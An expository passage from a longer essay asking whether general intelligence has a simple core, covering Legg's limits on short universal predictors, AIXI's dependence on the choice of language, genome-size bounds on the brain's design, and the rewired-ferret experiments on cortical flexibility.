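His criticism is sound, and it makes the question an empirical one. The simple-core hypothesis needs one short set of assumptions that suits language, vision, planning and most other problems people face. The theorem allows this, because those problems are a tiny and unusual part of all possible problems. Only experience with real learners can show whether these problems have enough in common for one set of assumptions to suit them.

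### Powerful predictors must be long

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) proved that no computable program can be both short and nearly as general as Solomonoff's method.

His proof uses a trick that the philosopher Hilary Putnam had used in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's plan for a formal logic of induction. For any predictor, we can build a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of what it predicts. For example, a predictor might predict whichever bit has been more common so far, and 0 when there is a tie. It first predicts 0, so the sequence starts with 1. Now 1 is more common, so it predicts 1 and the next bit is 0. That makes a tie, so it predicts 0 and the next bit is 1. The predictor is wrong every time, even though the resulting sequence, 101010…, is very simple.

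The program that generates such a sequence consists of the predictor plus a few instructions to reverse its answers. The sequence is therefore at most slightly more complex than the predictor p:

K(sequence) ≤ K(p) + c,

where c is a small constant. A predictor that eventually learns every sequence of complexity up to n must avoid this trap for all of them, so its own complexity must be at least about n. Legg also showed that a predictor only slightly longer than n bits is enough. Unlimited data and computing time make no difference to the result, and neither does letting the predictor give probabilities.

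The theorem rules out a short program that learns everything up to a high level of complexity, but a short program can still learn particular things that are far more complex than itself. For example, a predictor that looks for repetition can learn any repeating string, even if the repeated block is a million random bits long. The theorem therefore does not rule out a small learner that acquires a great deal of knowledge.

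Legg also found that sequences that only long predictors can learn are extremely slow to compute. A single short predictor can learn every sequence that some program can generate in fewer than 2^n steps for the first n symbols. After seeing n symbols, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and predicts the next symbol with one whose output matches the sequence so far. At 100 symbols, this takes about 6 × 10^60 steps. With unlimited time, a short predictor could therefore learn any sequence that a real process is likely to produce.

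Any predictor with limited computing time fails on a sequence that always does the opposite of what it predicts. Reversing a prediction takes almost no computation, so this sequence can be generated nearly as fast as the predictor runs. The output of a good cipher is similarly quick to generate but hard to predict without the key. A short, fast learner can therefore succeed widely in our world only if most of what it encounters is easier to learn than a cipher.

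Legg also concluded from Chaitin's theorem on the limits of proof that, beyond a complexity of roughly 1,000 bits, no ordinary system of axioms can prove that a given program learns all sequences up to that complexity. A learner can still work well without such a proof, but Legg expected that people would have to develop very general predictors mainly by experiment.

### A bad choice of language

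Solomonoff's weights depend on the programming language, but this does limited harm to prediction. If programs in one language are 7 bits longer than in another, the total penalty for bad forecasts rises by at most 7 bits. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved, however, that AIXI's dependence on the language can be enormous, though Hutter had expected it to be slight.

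Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that an agent can expect 0.3 by doing nothing and 0.9 by working. A hostile designer chooses a programming language in which a peculiar world has a very short program. This world behaves normally while the agent does nothing, but once the agent does anything else, it never gives a reward again. The designer can give this world so much weight that AIXI values work at less than 0.01, so AIXI does nothing. It never discovers its mistake, because the normal and peculiar worlds look the same to an idle agent. The language needn't be very strange, since in Leike and Hutter's construction an ordinary program needs only about 7 extra bits to run in it.

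A designer can use the same method to make AIXI follow almost any computable policy, as long as the policy earns some reward. The choice of language also affects a policy's intelligence score. Doing nothing scores close to the maximum in a suitable language, and AIXI scores close to zero in another. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. This dependence on language undermines the claim that the equation by itself singles out the most intelligent agent, and a full description of AIXI has to include the language.

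With a hostile language, AIXI still learns to predict the results of the actions it takes. Such languages also look contrived, and a designer who wasn't trying to sabotage the agent would be unlikely to choose one. But nobody has found an accepted definition of what makes a programming language natural. The physicist Markus Müller tried in 2010 to define it by how easily universal computers can simulate each other, and found that the calculation has no solution.

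The usual remedy is to make the agent explore more than the equation recommends. This works well where mistakes are reversible, as in a board game that restarts after every loss, but badly where one action can do permanent damage. Hutter had already described two possible worlds in which the first action leads either to full reward for ever or to none, and the right action in one world is the wrong one in the other. No agent can do well in both, because it learns which world it is in only after taking that action. The agent BayesExp explores enough to overcome any choice of language in the long run, but to do so it must sometimes take actions that, by its own calculations, are very likely to be disastrous.

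## The human genome as a limit on the size of the brain's design

AIXI has a short definition, but no computer can run it. The human brain is a general learner that works. A person grows from a single cell, and almost all the instructions that cell inherits are in its DNA, so the instructions for building a brain can't be much longer than that DNA.

DNA is a chain of base pairs. Each base pair is like a letter from a four-letter alphabet, so it can hold at most two bits. The human genome, the full set of these letters, has about 3 billion of them:

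3 × 10^9 base pairs × 2 bits = 6 × 10^9 bits = 750 megabytes.

Most cells carry two copies of the genome, one from each parent, but the copies are so similar that the second adds little information.

A list of the brain's connections would be far longer. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, puts the human brain at about 10^11 neurons, or nerve cells, and 10^14 synapses, the connections between them. To record where one synapse leads, the list has to pick out one neuron among 10^11, which takes about 37 bits:

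10^14 synapses × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10^15 bits.

This is about 617,000 times the capacity of the genome. Zador writes that the genome is too small by at least six orders of magnitude, or a factor of a million, which is more than these figures give. *A Theory of Natural Intelligence* (2022), by von der Malsburg, Stadelmann and Grewe, also compares a gigabyte of genome with a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of connections. It rounds both numbers up from figures whose ratio is 500,000.

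The argument holds even with much larger errors than this. Neurons connect mostly to others nearby, and a list that used this fact could be shorter. If each synapse had only 10,000 possible targets, identifying the right one would take about 13 bits, and the list would still be more than 200,000 times too long for the genome. Even at one bit per synapse, it would be about 17,000 times too long.

The roundworm *C. elegans* has a very small nervous system, with 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. A list of its connections would take only about 7 kilobytes, and its genome can hold 25 megabytes. Zador suggests that the worm's genome can in effect contain the whole list, and worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring. The human genome is too small to list the brain's connections, so it can contain only rules for growing them. Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck.

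Such rules can be very short. In animals with backbones, nerve fibres from the eye reach the brain in more or less random order, then sort themselves into a map in which neighbouring fibres end at neighbouring points. Listing the endpoints of a million fibres would take 20 bits per fibre, or 2.5 megabytes in all, while "neighbours connect to neighbours" takes one line. Von der Malsburg and colleagues attribute the sorting to a loop in which spontaneous activity passes through the existing connections and changes their strengths, which changes the next round of activity, until the wiring settles. They propose that this process wires the brain in general, a claim that goes well beyond the evidence from the eye.

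The genome limits the complexity of the recipe for growing a brain, but not the complexity of a particular adult brain. Growth is partly random, so the same recipe produces a different working brain each time. Even identical twins have different connections, and a full list of one twin's connections would include all those accidents. The futurist Ray Kurzweil makes a similar point in Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, where he says the genome specifies processes that start from randomness and then organize themselves. Chance can add any number of bits to the wiring without lengthening the genome, so von der Malsburg and colleagues are wrong to infer from the small genome that regular structure totally dominates the brain.

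### How much of the DNA matters

Much of the genome probably has no effect on the brain's design. According to figures Smith collected, a pufferfish has less than a quarter as much DNA as a zebrafish, and a plant called the whisk fern has nearly eighty times as much as a person.

Biologists find the DNA that matters by looking for places where natural selection has removed mutations. Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, compared the genomes of pairs of mammals. Copying errors sometimes insert or delete letters of DNA. Where these changes do no harm, they accumulate at random, and the distances between them follow a predictable pattern. The genomes had more long stretches without insertions or deletions than this pattern predicts, presumably because animals with changes there left fewer descendants.

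Humans and mice share only a small part of this protected DNA, because stretches outside the genes gain and lose their functions over tens of millions of years. Rands and colleagues therefore compared pairs of species at many evolutionary distances and extrapolated to the present. They estimated that selection now protects 8.2% of the human genome, with a range of 7.1% to 9.2%.

Estimates based on genetic variation among living people are similar. Harmful variants stay rare because their carriers have fewer children. In *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans*, Di, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) use the frequencies of variants to estimate that mutations do harm in about 7–9% of the noncoding genome, the part that doesn't code for proteins. They also cite a comparison of 240 mammals that gives a share of up to 10.7% for the whole genome.

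ENCODE, a large project to catalogue the activity of human DNA, reported a much higher figure, assigning a biochemical function to about 80% of the genome. A stretch of DNA could qualify if, for instance, a cell copied it into RNA, whether or not the copy did anything. Critics soon called this definition of function extremely loose, as *The Case for Junk DNA* (2014) recounts. The dispute continues, and *Genomic indicators of gene function* (2026) lists the critics' alternative explanations for such activity, including biological noise and experimental artifacts.

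| What counts as functional | Share of the genome | Capacity at two bits per letter |
|---|---|---|
| Selection has protected it in both humans and mice | 2.2% | 17 MB |
| Selection protects it in humans today | 8.2% | 62 MB |
| Mutations in it do harm, from the comparison of 240 mammals | up to 10.7% | 80 MB |
| At least one test detects biochemical activity | about 80% | 600 MB |

Selection is the better test of a design, because a position where any letter would do equally well holds no instructions. But selection can be too weak to detect, so 62 megabytes is an estimate, whereas 750 megabytes is a strict limit on what the DNA can hold. The estimate may be too high, because few letters carry their full two bits. Three letters of a gene have 64 possible combinations, or 6 bits, but they specify only one of twenty amino acids or a stop signal, which takes about 4.4 bits. The 62 megabytes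 also cover the whole body, including the liver and the immune system.

### Two routes to 25 megabytes

In 2010, Kurzweil estimated the brain's share of the genome at 25 megabytes, in a calculation the biologist PZ Myers quotes in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*. Kurzweil started with 800 million bytes for the whole genome and reduced them to 50 million by removing repetition and applying lossless compression, which allows the original to be restored exactly. He assigned half of that to the brain and equated the 25 million bytes with about a million lines of code. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski agreed that a million lines might be enough to simulate a brain.

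The compression step is weak. Kurzweil's usual example of repetition is Alu, a sequence with over a million copies in the genome. By Smith's figures, these copies make up only about 11% of human DNA, so deleting every one would leave some 670 megabytes. Programs that compress human DNA without losing anything save only about a fifth. Getting down to 50 megabytes means discarding DNA as useless, which requires evidence about its function. The later studies of selection support a figure near 50 megabytes, but for a different reason. Kurzweil's quoted argument gives no reason for assigning half of the 50 megabytes to the brain, and many genes work both in the brain and elsewhere in the body.

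Yudkowsky reached 25 megabytes from the theory of evolution. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, argued as follows:

1. In mammals, selection removes roughly half of each generation, which supplies one bit of information.
2. Copying DNA introduces about one error per 100 million letters in each generation.
3. Each harmful mutation eventually costs one death. A mild one, which kills one carrier in 10,000, spreads to about 10,000 carriers before it causes that death.
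4. If a genome had many more than 100 million meaningful letters, errors would arise faster than deaths could remove them. At two bits per letter, 100 million letters come to 25 megabytes.

Yudkowsky then wrote a simulation to check the result, but the simulation did not show the predicted limit. He added a note advising readers not to cite the calculation.

According to a summary on LessWrong, the forum that hosts the post, the mistake is overlooking that one death can remove many mutations at once. Suppose the members of a population carry an average of 10,000 harmful mutations each. Sexual reproduction shuffles these at random, so the number typically varies by about 100, the square root of 10,000. If the half with the most mutations dies, the average falls by about 80. The population can therefore withstand about 80 new mutations per birth instead of one.

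Under these assumptions, the limit rises far above 3 billion letters and no longer restricts the human genome, though real selection is never that exact. The correction requires sexual reproduction. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) notes that the usual relation between deaths and information gained applies to asexual populations and fails when parents' genes recombine.

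The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had argued in the comments that even if selection chooses only a few bits per generation, copying and chance can turn them into a much longer sequence in which nearly every letter is useful. Yudkowsky accepted this point about how fast useful DNA can grow, but replied that copying errors still affect the useful letters, so the limit on their total number would stand. The simulation later undermined the part of the argument on which this reply depended.

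The two figures of 25 megabytes agree by coincidence, so neither confirms the other.

### Smith's 6 or 81 kilobytes

Smith's estimate is far smaller because he measured the chemistry that DNA produces instead of the DNA itself. He argued that development depends on how the chemicals in a cell speed up or slow down each other's production. A description of these interactions would then be enough, in principle, to predict how a person grows.

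Smith's simpler model has 33,000 chemicals: one protein for each of 23,000 genes, and 10,000 others. He assumed that, on average, two others directly affect each chemical. Identifying those two takes 29 bits. He allowed 48 bits for the strengths of these and other effects, and 5 for the chemical's starting concentration. At 82 bits per chemical, the network takes about 2.7 million bits, though Smith gives 2.4 million, apparently because of an arithmetic error. A second model, which treats the pieces of each gene as separate items, has 414,800 chemicals and takes 32 million bits by his count.

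Smith's estimate for the whole human body is therefore about 300 kilobytes or 4 megabytes. He divided these by 50, on the grounds that human and chimpanzee DNA are about 98% the same, and got 6 or 81 kilobytes for human intelligence.

The division by 50 is the weakest step. The percentage of matching letters does not measure how much of the design is shared, since one changed letter can alter a great deal or nothing. As Smith acknowledges, the result also describes only what must be added to an "unintelligent" animal to make a person. It leaves out eyesight, memory and every other ability that the two species share, so an engineer starting from scratch needs the figures from before the division.

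Those figures are uncertain too. Nobody had measured the average number of influences on each chemical, although Smith thought published charts of metabolism roughly supported his choice. He allowed for a factor-of-three error in either direction. The estimate also assumes that someone already has the general laws of chemistry and a way to simulate cells as they move, divide and press against each other.

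Smith compared his result with a protein-based estimate by the computer scientist Eric Baum. Spelling out a typical protein of 300 amino acids takes about 1,300 bits, but many different proteins can do the same job. In one experiment, about one in 10^11 random chains of 80 amino acids could bind to ATP, a molecule that supplies cells with energy. Picking a working chain from a long list of random ones therefore takes only about 37 bits. With Smith's corrections, multiplying this by the number of genes and doubling it to allow for gene control gives 1.7 million bits. Smith calls this a "rather dramatic extrapolation from one data point", because binding ATP may be much easier than what most proteins do.

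He also listed the sizes of some existing programs. A fairly weak chess program took 229 kilobytes of compressed code, nearly three times his larger estimate for human intelligence. If he is right, plenty of programs are already as long as one for human intelligence would need to be, and the difficulty is knowing what to write.

### Myers's objection: a genome is not a program

Myers rejected Kurzweil's premise that the genome contains the brain's design. He wrote, "The genome is not the program; it's the data." In his view, the program is development itself, in which cells signal to each other and respond to their surroundings. One of his examples is RHEB, a 184-amino-acid protein that helps control how cells multiply. By Kurzweil's reckoning, it would come to about 12 bytes. But nobody could work out its function from its sequence, so biologists had to disturb it and the proteins it works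 with and observe the effects.

Kurzweil replied that he had used the genome only to estimate how much information a brain's design needs, and was not proposing to build a brain from it. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, answered that interactions keep adding information during development, so the size of the genome cannot limit the complexity of the brain. He compared Kurzweil to someone who counts the transistors in a computer chip and concludes that all the software it runs must be equally simple.

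The comparison fails because programmers write software separately and then install it, while nobody installs anything in an embryo. Whatever the embryo has beyond its genome must come from the egg, the womb, the laws of physics, chance or experience. Interactions among these can make the result look far more complicated, but like AlphaZero's games against itself, they add almost no information in Kolmogorov's sense.

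Myers is right that a genome does nothing without a cell to read it. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, replies that the genome also specifies the cell's machinery. It contains the genes for the molecules that copy DNA and build proteins. This is a good reply, but it is circular, because a cell needs those molecules before it can make more of them. Many compilers, the programs that translate code for a machine, have the same problem. They are written in the language they translate, so someone has to supply a working copy first.

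The egg supplies that copy, so the total should include a description of the egg, which is probably short. The code that assigns an amino acid or a stop signal to each of the 64 three-letter words takes fewer than 300 bits. The starting concentrations in Smith's two models take about 20 and 260 kilobytes. These figures leave out the arrangement of the egg's contents, which would have to take thousands of times as much information to rival the genome. Chemical tags attached to DNA also carry some inherited information, but Byrnes expects them to add much less than the DNA itself.

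Cloning supports the view that most of the differences between species are in the DNA. Biologists have put the DNA of African wildcats into the eggs of domestic cats, and domestic cats then gave birth to wildcat kittens. The two animals are close relatives, though, so the experiment shows little about how much information their eggs share.

Myers's argument about understanding is much stronger. He correctly predicted that by 2020 nobody would be able to put an unknown protein's sequence into a computer and get back a complete description of its functions. By the end of that year, DeepMind's AlphaFold could predict the shapes of many proteins, but not everything they do in a cell. Kurzweil had used the small genome to support his forecast that people would understand the brain's basic principles within two decades. But the genome's size is poor evidence for any date, because a short text can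 take a very long time to decipher.

### A computer made of chemistry

Another objection concerns the language. The genome is short in a language that chemistry "runs", and the constant in Kolmogorov complexity could make the same design much longer on an ordinary computer. One way to translate it would be to simulate the chemistry:

K(recipe for a brain) ≤ genome + description of the egg and womb + chemistry simulator.

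The simulator can be short because the relevant laws of physics take up only a few pages, so the constant is small if running time doesn't matter. But no computer could follow every molecule of an embryo through nine months of growth. A practical program would have to replace most of the chemistry with shortcuts, each of which would add to its length, and nobody knows how long it would become.

The program could well be shorter than the genome, too. Much of the genome deals with problems that a programmer doesn't have, such as keeping cells alive. Some abilities are also far easier to write in code than to grow from cells. Multiplying large numbers, for example, takes a few lines of code, but most people do it badly. On the other hand, evolution has had billions of years to exploit chemical effects that the genome doesn't have to specify. A substance that spreads through tissue gets weaker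 with distance, so a cell can find its position from the concentration around it, without instructions for measuring length. The genome's size is a reasonable first guess at the length of an efficient program, but it isn't a limit.

In principle, the laws of physics could hold part of the brain's design. Thirty billion digits of a physical constant could contain 100 billion bits, far more than the genome. But brains work in warm, noisy tissue, and there is no sign that the billionth digit of any constant affects them. The constants were also the same long before brains existed, whereas genomes have changed along with the brains they produce.

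### What experience adds

People learn to speak and do arithmetic after birth, and the size of the genome does not limit how much they can learn. Smith reviewed experiments on memory and estimated that people retain about 5 bits a second from reading or listening. At that rate, for 16 hours a day, a person would take between eight days and four months to learn as much information as his two descriptions of the human body contain. Learning as much as the 62 megabytes of protected DNA would take under five years, and reaching the capacity of the whole genome would take about 57.

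These are rough figures, and von der Malsburg and colleagues cite a rate of only 1 or 2 bits a second. The raw input is much larger. Smith estimates that the eyes alone take in about 4 × 10^15 bits over a lifetime, about as many as it would take to list all the brain's connections. People can recall very little of this input, but it may shape their brains' wiring in ways that memory tests do not measure.

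All of this is compatible with a short design, since a machine could have lessons too. But the genome may also be short because it relies on a human environment. If every child in some region sees bears, or pictures of bears, the genome doesn't need to encode what a bear looks like. It only needs to encode a readiness to notice large animals and to learn from frightened adults. A machine that grows up without a body or a family might need some of that information in its design, or from another source.

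### Evolution's search

The genome's length is also a poor measure of how hard it was to find. Smith estimates that between 3 × 10^42 and 4 × 10^44 organisms have lived on Earth, not counting viruses. If each had been an independent random guess, together they could have been expected to find a particular string of only about 148 bits, while the protected part of the human genome can hold about 500 million bits. Evolution got further than random guessing would have because it keeps partial successes, so each organism starts with almost everything its ancestors' genomes had accumulated.

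Engineers can trace failures to their causes, as Turing hoped, and copy ideas from one project to another. But they can't test every small change in a complete animal living in the real world, as evolution did. Zador describes evolution as an outer learning process around each animal's own learning, with data from the lives of "countless quadrillions" of individuals. If a brain's learning rules are short but depend on details that only such a process could discover, a research team could know roughly how long the rules are and still have little idea how to find them.

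Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy used the genome's size to help forecast when AI might transform the economy. The genome anchor, one of the report's several comparisons with biology, assumes that such an AI would have about as many parameters as the genome has bytes, roughly 750 million, and would do about as much computation per second as a brain. Training it would still take far more computation than anyone had used on a model by 2020. The comparison between parameters and bytes is loose, because a trained network's parameters also store what it learned from its data, and a genome holds nothing its owner learned.

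### Room for many mechanisms

Taking as given the egg, chemistry, a human upbringing and the brain's computing power, 750 megabytes is enough to specify a general intelligence. Evidence from selection suggests that about 62 megabytes is enough. That is around half of the billion bits that Turing allowed for a finished mind, and roughly a third of the size of Cyc's 30 million assertions. Cyc recorded facts, which a genome mostly leaves to experience, but its size shows that people could write a specification this long by hand if they knew what to write.

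Sixty-two megabytes is also about 1,500 times as long as Nielsen's thousand-line program. As plain text, it would fill more than a hundred novels. This space could hold one learning procedure and a great deal of biology, or 200 kilobytes of separate instructions for each of 300 brain regions. The genome therefore has room for either a single principle or Minsky's society of many different mechanisms.

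Byrnes has a better argument for a simple core. People can learn to design rockets, though our ancestors' lives resembled rocket engineering only in the most general ways, such as that patterns tend to recur and large things consist of smaller things. A learner that relies only on assumptions this broad shouldn't need to be enormously complicated. He grants that the brain also contains many special instructions, such as which muscles to contract to vomit, but a machine can do without those. The argument is persuasive about the part of the brain that learns engineering, but it doesn't settle how much that part depends on specialized instincts, such as an infant's interest in faces and voices, to direct its attention to things worth learning.

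## Rewired ferrets and artificial genomes: a general learner or compressed instincts?

The human genome's limited space might hold instructions for growing one general learning mechanism, which then picks up nearly all of a person's abilities from experience. Or it might hold many separate abilities in compressed form, such as recognizing faces or fearing snakes, which development unpacks into working circuits before the animal has learned anything. A general learner would support the idea that intelligence has a simple core. If the genome instead holds compressed instincts, anyone building a thinking machine may have to rediscover a long list of abilities one at a time.

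Most of the argument concerns the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which people use for seeing, hearing, speaking and planning.

### A cortex built alike throughout

In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the cortex consists of one basic unit repeated many times. He described this unit, the minicolumn, as a vertical cord of cells that forms as young neurons migrate into place. *Is the cerebral cortex modular* (1990) explains that the idea appealed to researchers because whatever they learned about one unit would apply to the whole cortex. Some other neural structures do repeat in this way, including the part of a fly's brain that handles vision, but the article questions whether the cortex has such a unit.

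The inventor Jeff Hawkins popularized the idea in a 2004 book, crediting Mountcastle with discovering "a common algorithm" that every region of the cortex performs. The Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle* objects that Mountcastle claimed only that the columns process information in a similar way. These claims differ because two areas could both sharpen contrasts in whatever signals they receive without sharing a procedure that could learn either vision or language.

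Even Zador, who argues for innate abilities, accepts that the visual and auditory cortex have similar wiring, with some peculiarities in each. He thinks one standard circuit with minor variations may serve many purposes. So the two sides can agree about a standard circuit and still disagree about how much it can do before it has learned anything.

### Sending vision to the auditory cortex

If cortical areas differ mainly in the signals they receive, changing those signals should change what an area becomes. Mriganka Sur's group at MIT tested this in newborn ferrets. At that age, nerve fibres from the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses, have not yet grown into the cortex.

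*Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) describes surgery on ferrets one day after birth. The surgeons disconnected the auditory part of the thalamus from its normal input and destroyed the superior colliculus, one of the places where fibres from the eyes usually end. Some of those fibres then grew into the auditory thalamus instead. The surgeons left its connections to the auditory cortex intact, so these now carried signals from the eyes. The tests began after the ferrets had grown up.

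In a normal visual cortex, many neurons respond best to edges at a particular tilt, such as vertical or 45 degrees. Neighbouring neurons mostly respond best to similar tilts. Regions tuned to different tilts meet at some points, called pinwheel centres, like the slices of a pie. A chart of these tilts across the cortex is called an orientation map.

The researchers showed the adult ferrets striped patterns at different tilts and photographed the exposed cortex, because active tissue reflects slightly less light. All four rewired ferrets they photographed had an orientation map in the auditory cortex. In two normal ferrets, the stripes produced no measurable activity there. The researchers also injected a tracer at single spots in the cortex to find the cells connected to each spot.

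| | Normal visual cortex | Rewired auditory cortex | Normal auditory cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity for tilt | sharp | equally sharp | no response to stripes |
| Pinwheel centres per square millimetre | 4.5 | 1.1 | none |
| Patches of cells connected to one spot | about 12 | about 12 | about 4 |

The map in the rewired cortex was coarser and less regular than in a normal visual cortex, though single neurons were just as selective. The connections within the cortex had also changed, although nobody had operated on them. They tended to join regions that responded most strongly to the same tilt, as they do in the visual cortex.

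*A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex*, an earlier paper from the same group, reports a different change in rewired ferrets. Their auditory cortex contained a two-dimensional map of what the eyes saw, whereas it normally arranges sounds by pitch, along one dimension.

### Did the ferrets see or hear the light?

A map in the cortex does not show what the animal perceives. According to an old belief, activity in the auditory cortex should always feel like sound, in which case the rewired ferrets would have heard the stripes. Georgia State University's account of work by Sur's co-author Sarah Pallas explains this belief with the example of pressing gently on a closed eyelid, which produces flashes of light because activity in the visual pathway feels like light whatever causes it.

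The group therefore rewired only one side of the brain in some ferrets. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains the test. The ferrets learned to go left when the normal side received a light and right when they heard a sound. Then the researchers showed a light to the rewired side. The ferrets went left, though they should have gone right if they perceived the light as a sound.

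Further surgery showed that the ferrets were using their rewired auditory cortex to detect the light. Makin and Krakauer (2023) recount in *Against cortical reorganisation* that the ferrets still detected the light after the researchers destroyed the normal visual part of the thalamus. When the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets mostly stopped detecting the light but still responded to sounds.

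The test was crude, however, because an animal can detect a light without perceiving orientation, so the ferrets may not have used their orientation maps. They could also tell finer stripes from coarser ones, but not as well as ferrets with a normal visual pathway. In *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Nielsen counts the experiments as only limited evidence for common principles of learning, for much the same reason.

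Makin and Krakauer go further and deny that the auditory cortex took on a new function. In their view, it and the visual cortex already performed the same general operations, such as amplifying signals from the thalamus and suppressing activity in neighbouring cells. The original experimenters suggested something similar. This is a good objection to the idea that any piece of cortex can become anything, but it supports Mountcastle's idea that areas with similar circuits differ because of their inputs. Either way, the experiment covers only two sensory areas. Makin and Krakauer point out that nobody knows what would have happened if the researchers had sent visual signals to the prefrontal cortex, which has a different structure and is used for planning in people.

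An orientation map also requires much less than general intelligence, because it can form through simple rules that strengthen or weaken connections according to how much the animal uses them. The ferret experiments are therefore good evidence that such rules work on more than one kind of input, but weak evidence that one procedure could learn both vision and algebra.

Sur did not claim that the cortex is infinitely flexible. In MIT News' *MIT researcher finds that part of brain used for hearing can learn*, he said that input from the environment does not "write on a blank slate". The rewired thalamus also kept its normal arrangement of cells, according to *Connectivity-based structural and functional parcellation of the human cortex using diffusion imaging*.

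### Minsky's society and the differences between areas

Minsky expected the differences among the brain's parts to matter more than any common circuit. In *The Society of Mind*, he called the mind's many small processes agents, none of them intelligent alone. A child building a tower of blocks, for example, might use one agent to find a block, another to grasp it and another to let it go. When reviewers criticized the book, Minsky cited the variety of the brain's regions and argued that a word like "understanding" really refers to "complex assemblies of machinery".

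Nielsen adds two kinds of evidence for this view. Evolutionary psychologists have found complex behaviours common to every human culture, including music, dance, swear words and the use of verbs. Neuroanatomists have found that many abilities depend on particular brain areas, which are in roughly the same place in everyone.

But a shared location does not prove that an ability is innate. Literate adults use roughly the same patch of cortex to recognize written words, yet people invented writing only about five thousand years ago. If the same kinds of signals arrive at the same places in every brain, a general learner will develop a similar arrangement in each one.

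Differences that exist before experience are better evidence. Makin and Krakauer report that the cortex's map of the body, with a separate patch for each part, is largely complete at birth. Genes give each area its identity early in development, and electrical activity then adjusts it. A fetus moves and feels, so experience may contribute something, but the womb offers little variety.

Brain damage in babies also tests whether any part of the cortex can learn any job. If it can, healthy areas should take over the work of damaged ones. Yet most children who have a stroke around the time of birth develop lifelong disabilities. Some learn to speak normally after damage to the left side of the brain, where most people mainly process language. In those children, language activity appears in the matching areas on the right, which also take part in language in healthy people. Makin and Krakauer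 conclude that recovery depends on circuits that were already suited to the job.

They describe a more controlled case in mice, which have a separate patch of cortex for each large whisker. After researchers destroyed one patch, neurons next to it did not switch to the whisker that patch had served. Some of them had responded weakly to that whisker all along, and these responses became stronger only when the researchers plucked all the other whiskers, so that the mouse had to rely on that one.

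These cases are evidence against the idea that the cortex is made of interchangeable parts, but a general learner could fail in the same way. A stroke often destroys long-distance connections as well as cells, so the surviving cortex may not receive the signals it would need to learn from.

### Animals that are ready at birth

Zador bases his case for compressed instincts on how little time animals have to learn. One artificial system learned to answer questions about pictures from more than ten million labelled examples. By Zador's rough count, a child would have to ask a question every second for a year to get as many. Other animals have much less time. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are ready to hunt as soon as they hatch.

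Some researchers expect animals to have a better learning algorithm that needs no labels. Zador doubts any algorithm could be good enough to explain what a newborn spider can do. He thinks most of the learning happened in advance, through evolution. His best example is two related species of deer mice that dig different kinds of burrow. When mothers of one species raise pups of the other, the pups still dig the same kind of burrow as their biological parents.

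Natural selection can explain why such abilities are common. Suppose one species reaches 98% of its adult performance at birth, while a competitor starts at 50% and needs a month to learn the rest. If both end up equally good, the first will outcompete the second because more of its young survive that month. Learning is an advantage when the world changes too fast for evolution to keep up. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the fruit is this year.

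Most abilities combine instinct and learning. Monkeys raised without ever seeing a face prefer faces the first time they see them, but they still have to learn who is who. Young rats form a mental map the first time they explore outside the nest, though their genes could not encode what is out there.

The deer mice and the spiders leave little doubt that complex behaviour can be innate, but they do not show that the cortex contains innate behaviour. Spiders have no cortex, and Zador himself calls humans an outlier because we spend much longer learning than other animals.

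### A learner and a set of instincts side by side

Byrnes thinks the brain contains both a general learner and a set of instincts, in different places. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, last revised in 2026, he argues that more than 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch, meaning that its output is no more useful than chance until it has learned something. This part includes the cortex, the cerebellum at the back of the brain, and the striatum beneath the cortex. The rest, mainly the brainstem and the hypothalamus, works from birth and contains the instincts. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* uses Byrnes's names for the two parts, the learning subsystem and the steering subsystem.

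Zador's animal examples fit this view. Mice have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to another that makes them run, so they don't need the cortex to escape. Byrnes objects that Zador treats the brain as one thing and never considers that the cortex might differ from the brainstem in this respect.

The two parts can also produce an instinct together. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognize a good song but can't produce one. The learning part tries out sounds and keeps those that the brainstem rates highly, so every bird of the species learns much the same song. The genome has to encode only the standard for judging songs, which may take much less information than encoding the movements for singing them.

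Evidence from newborns partly supports this division. Byrnes cites a 2023 review by Blumberg and Adolph, which finds that the cortex does not control the movements of the eyes, face or limbs at birth and gains control gradually over the first year and beyond. But experiments on babies are hard to interpret. Two respected books report that newborns imitate adults who stick out their tongues, but newborns also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music. By three months, a baby has been awake for about four million seconds, so an ability that appears then may be learned.

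Byrnes also argues from the similarity of cortical areas. Adults use different areas for vision, language and movement, but if these areas all run roughly the same algorithm, their functions must differ because of what they have learned. He adds that the older parts of the cortex, with three layers of cells, change gradually into the newer parts, with six. Adjusting one algorithm's settings could produce this kind of gradual change, but an algorithm could not turn gradually into an unrelated one and still work at every step. He accepts that the areas differ, and compares the differences to settings such as how fast a network learns.

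Byrnes also points to wiring that appears to be random. The cerebellum has about 50 billion tiny neurons called granule cells, which mix incoming signals in many combinations. If each cell receives a random combination, evolution can't have set in advance how later cells use these combinations, so the later cells have to learn. Byrnes infers the randomness partly from the size of the genome and partly from genetically identical fruit flies, which have different wiring in a similar structure. This is a strong argument about the cerebellum, but by his own account people can live independently and hold a job without one. He believes that many areas of the cortex contain similar cells.

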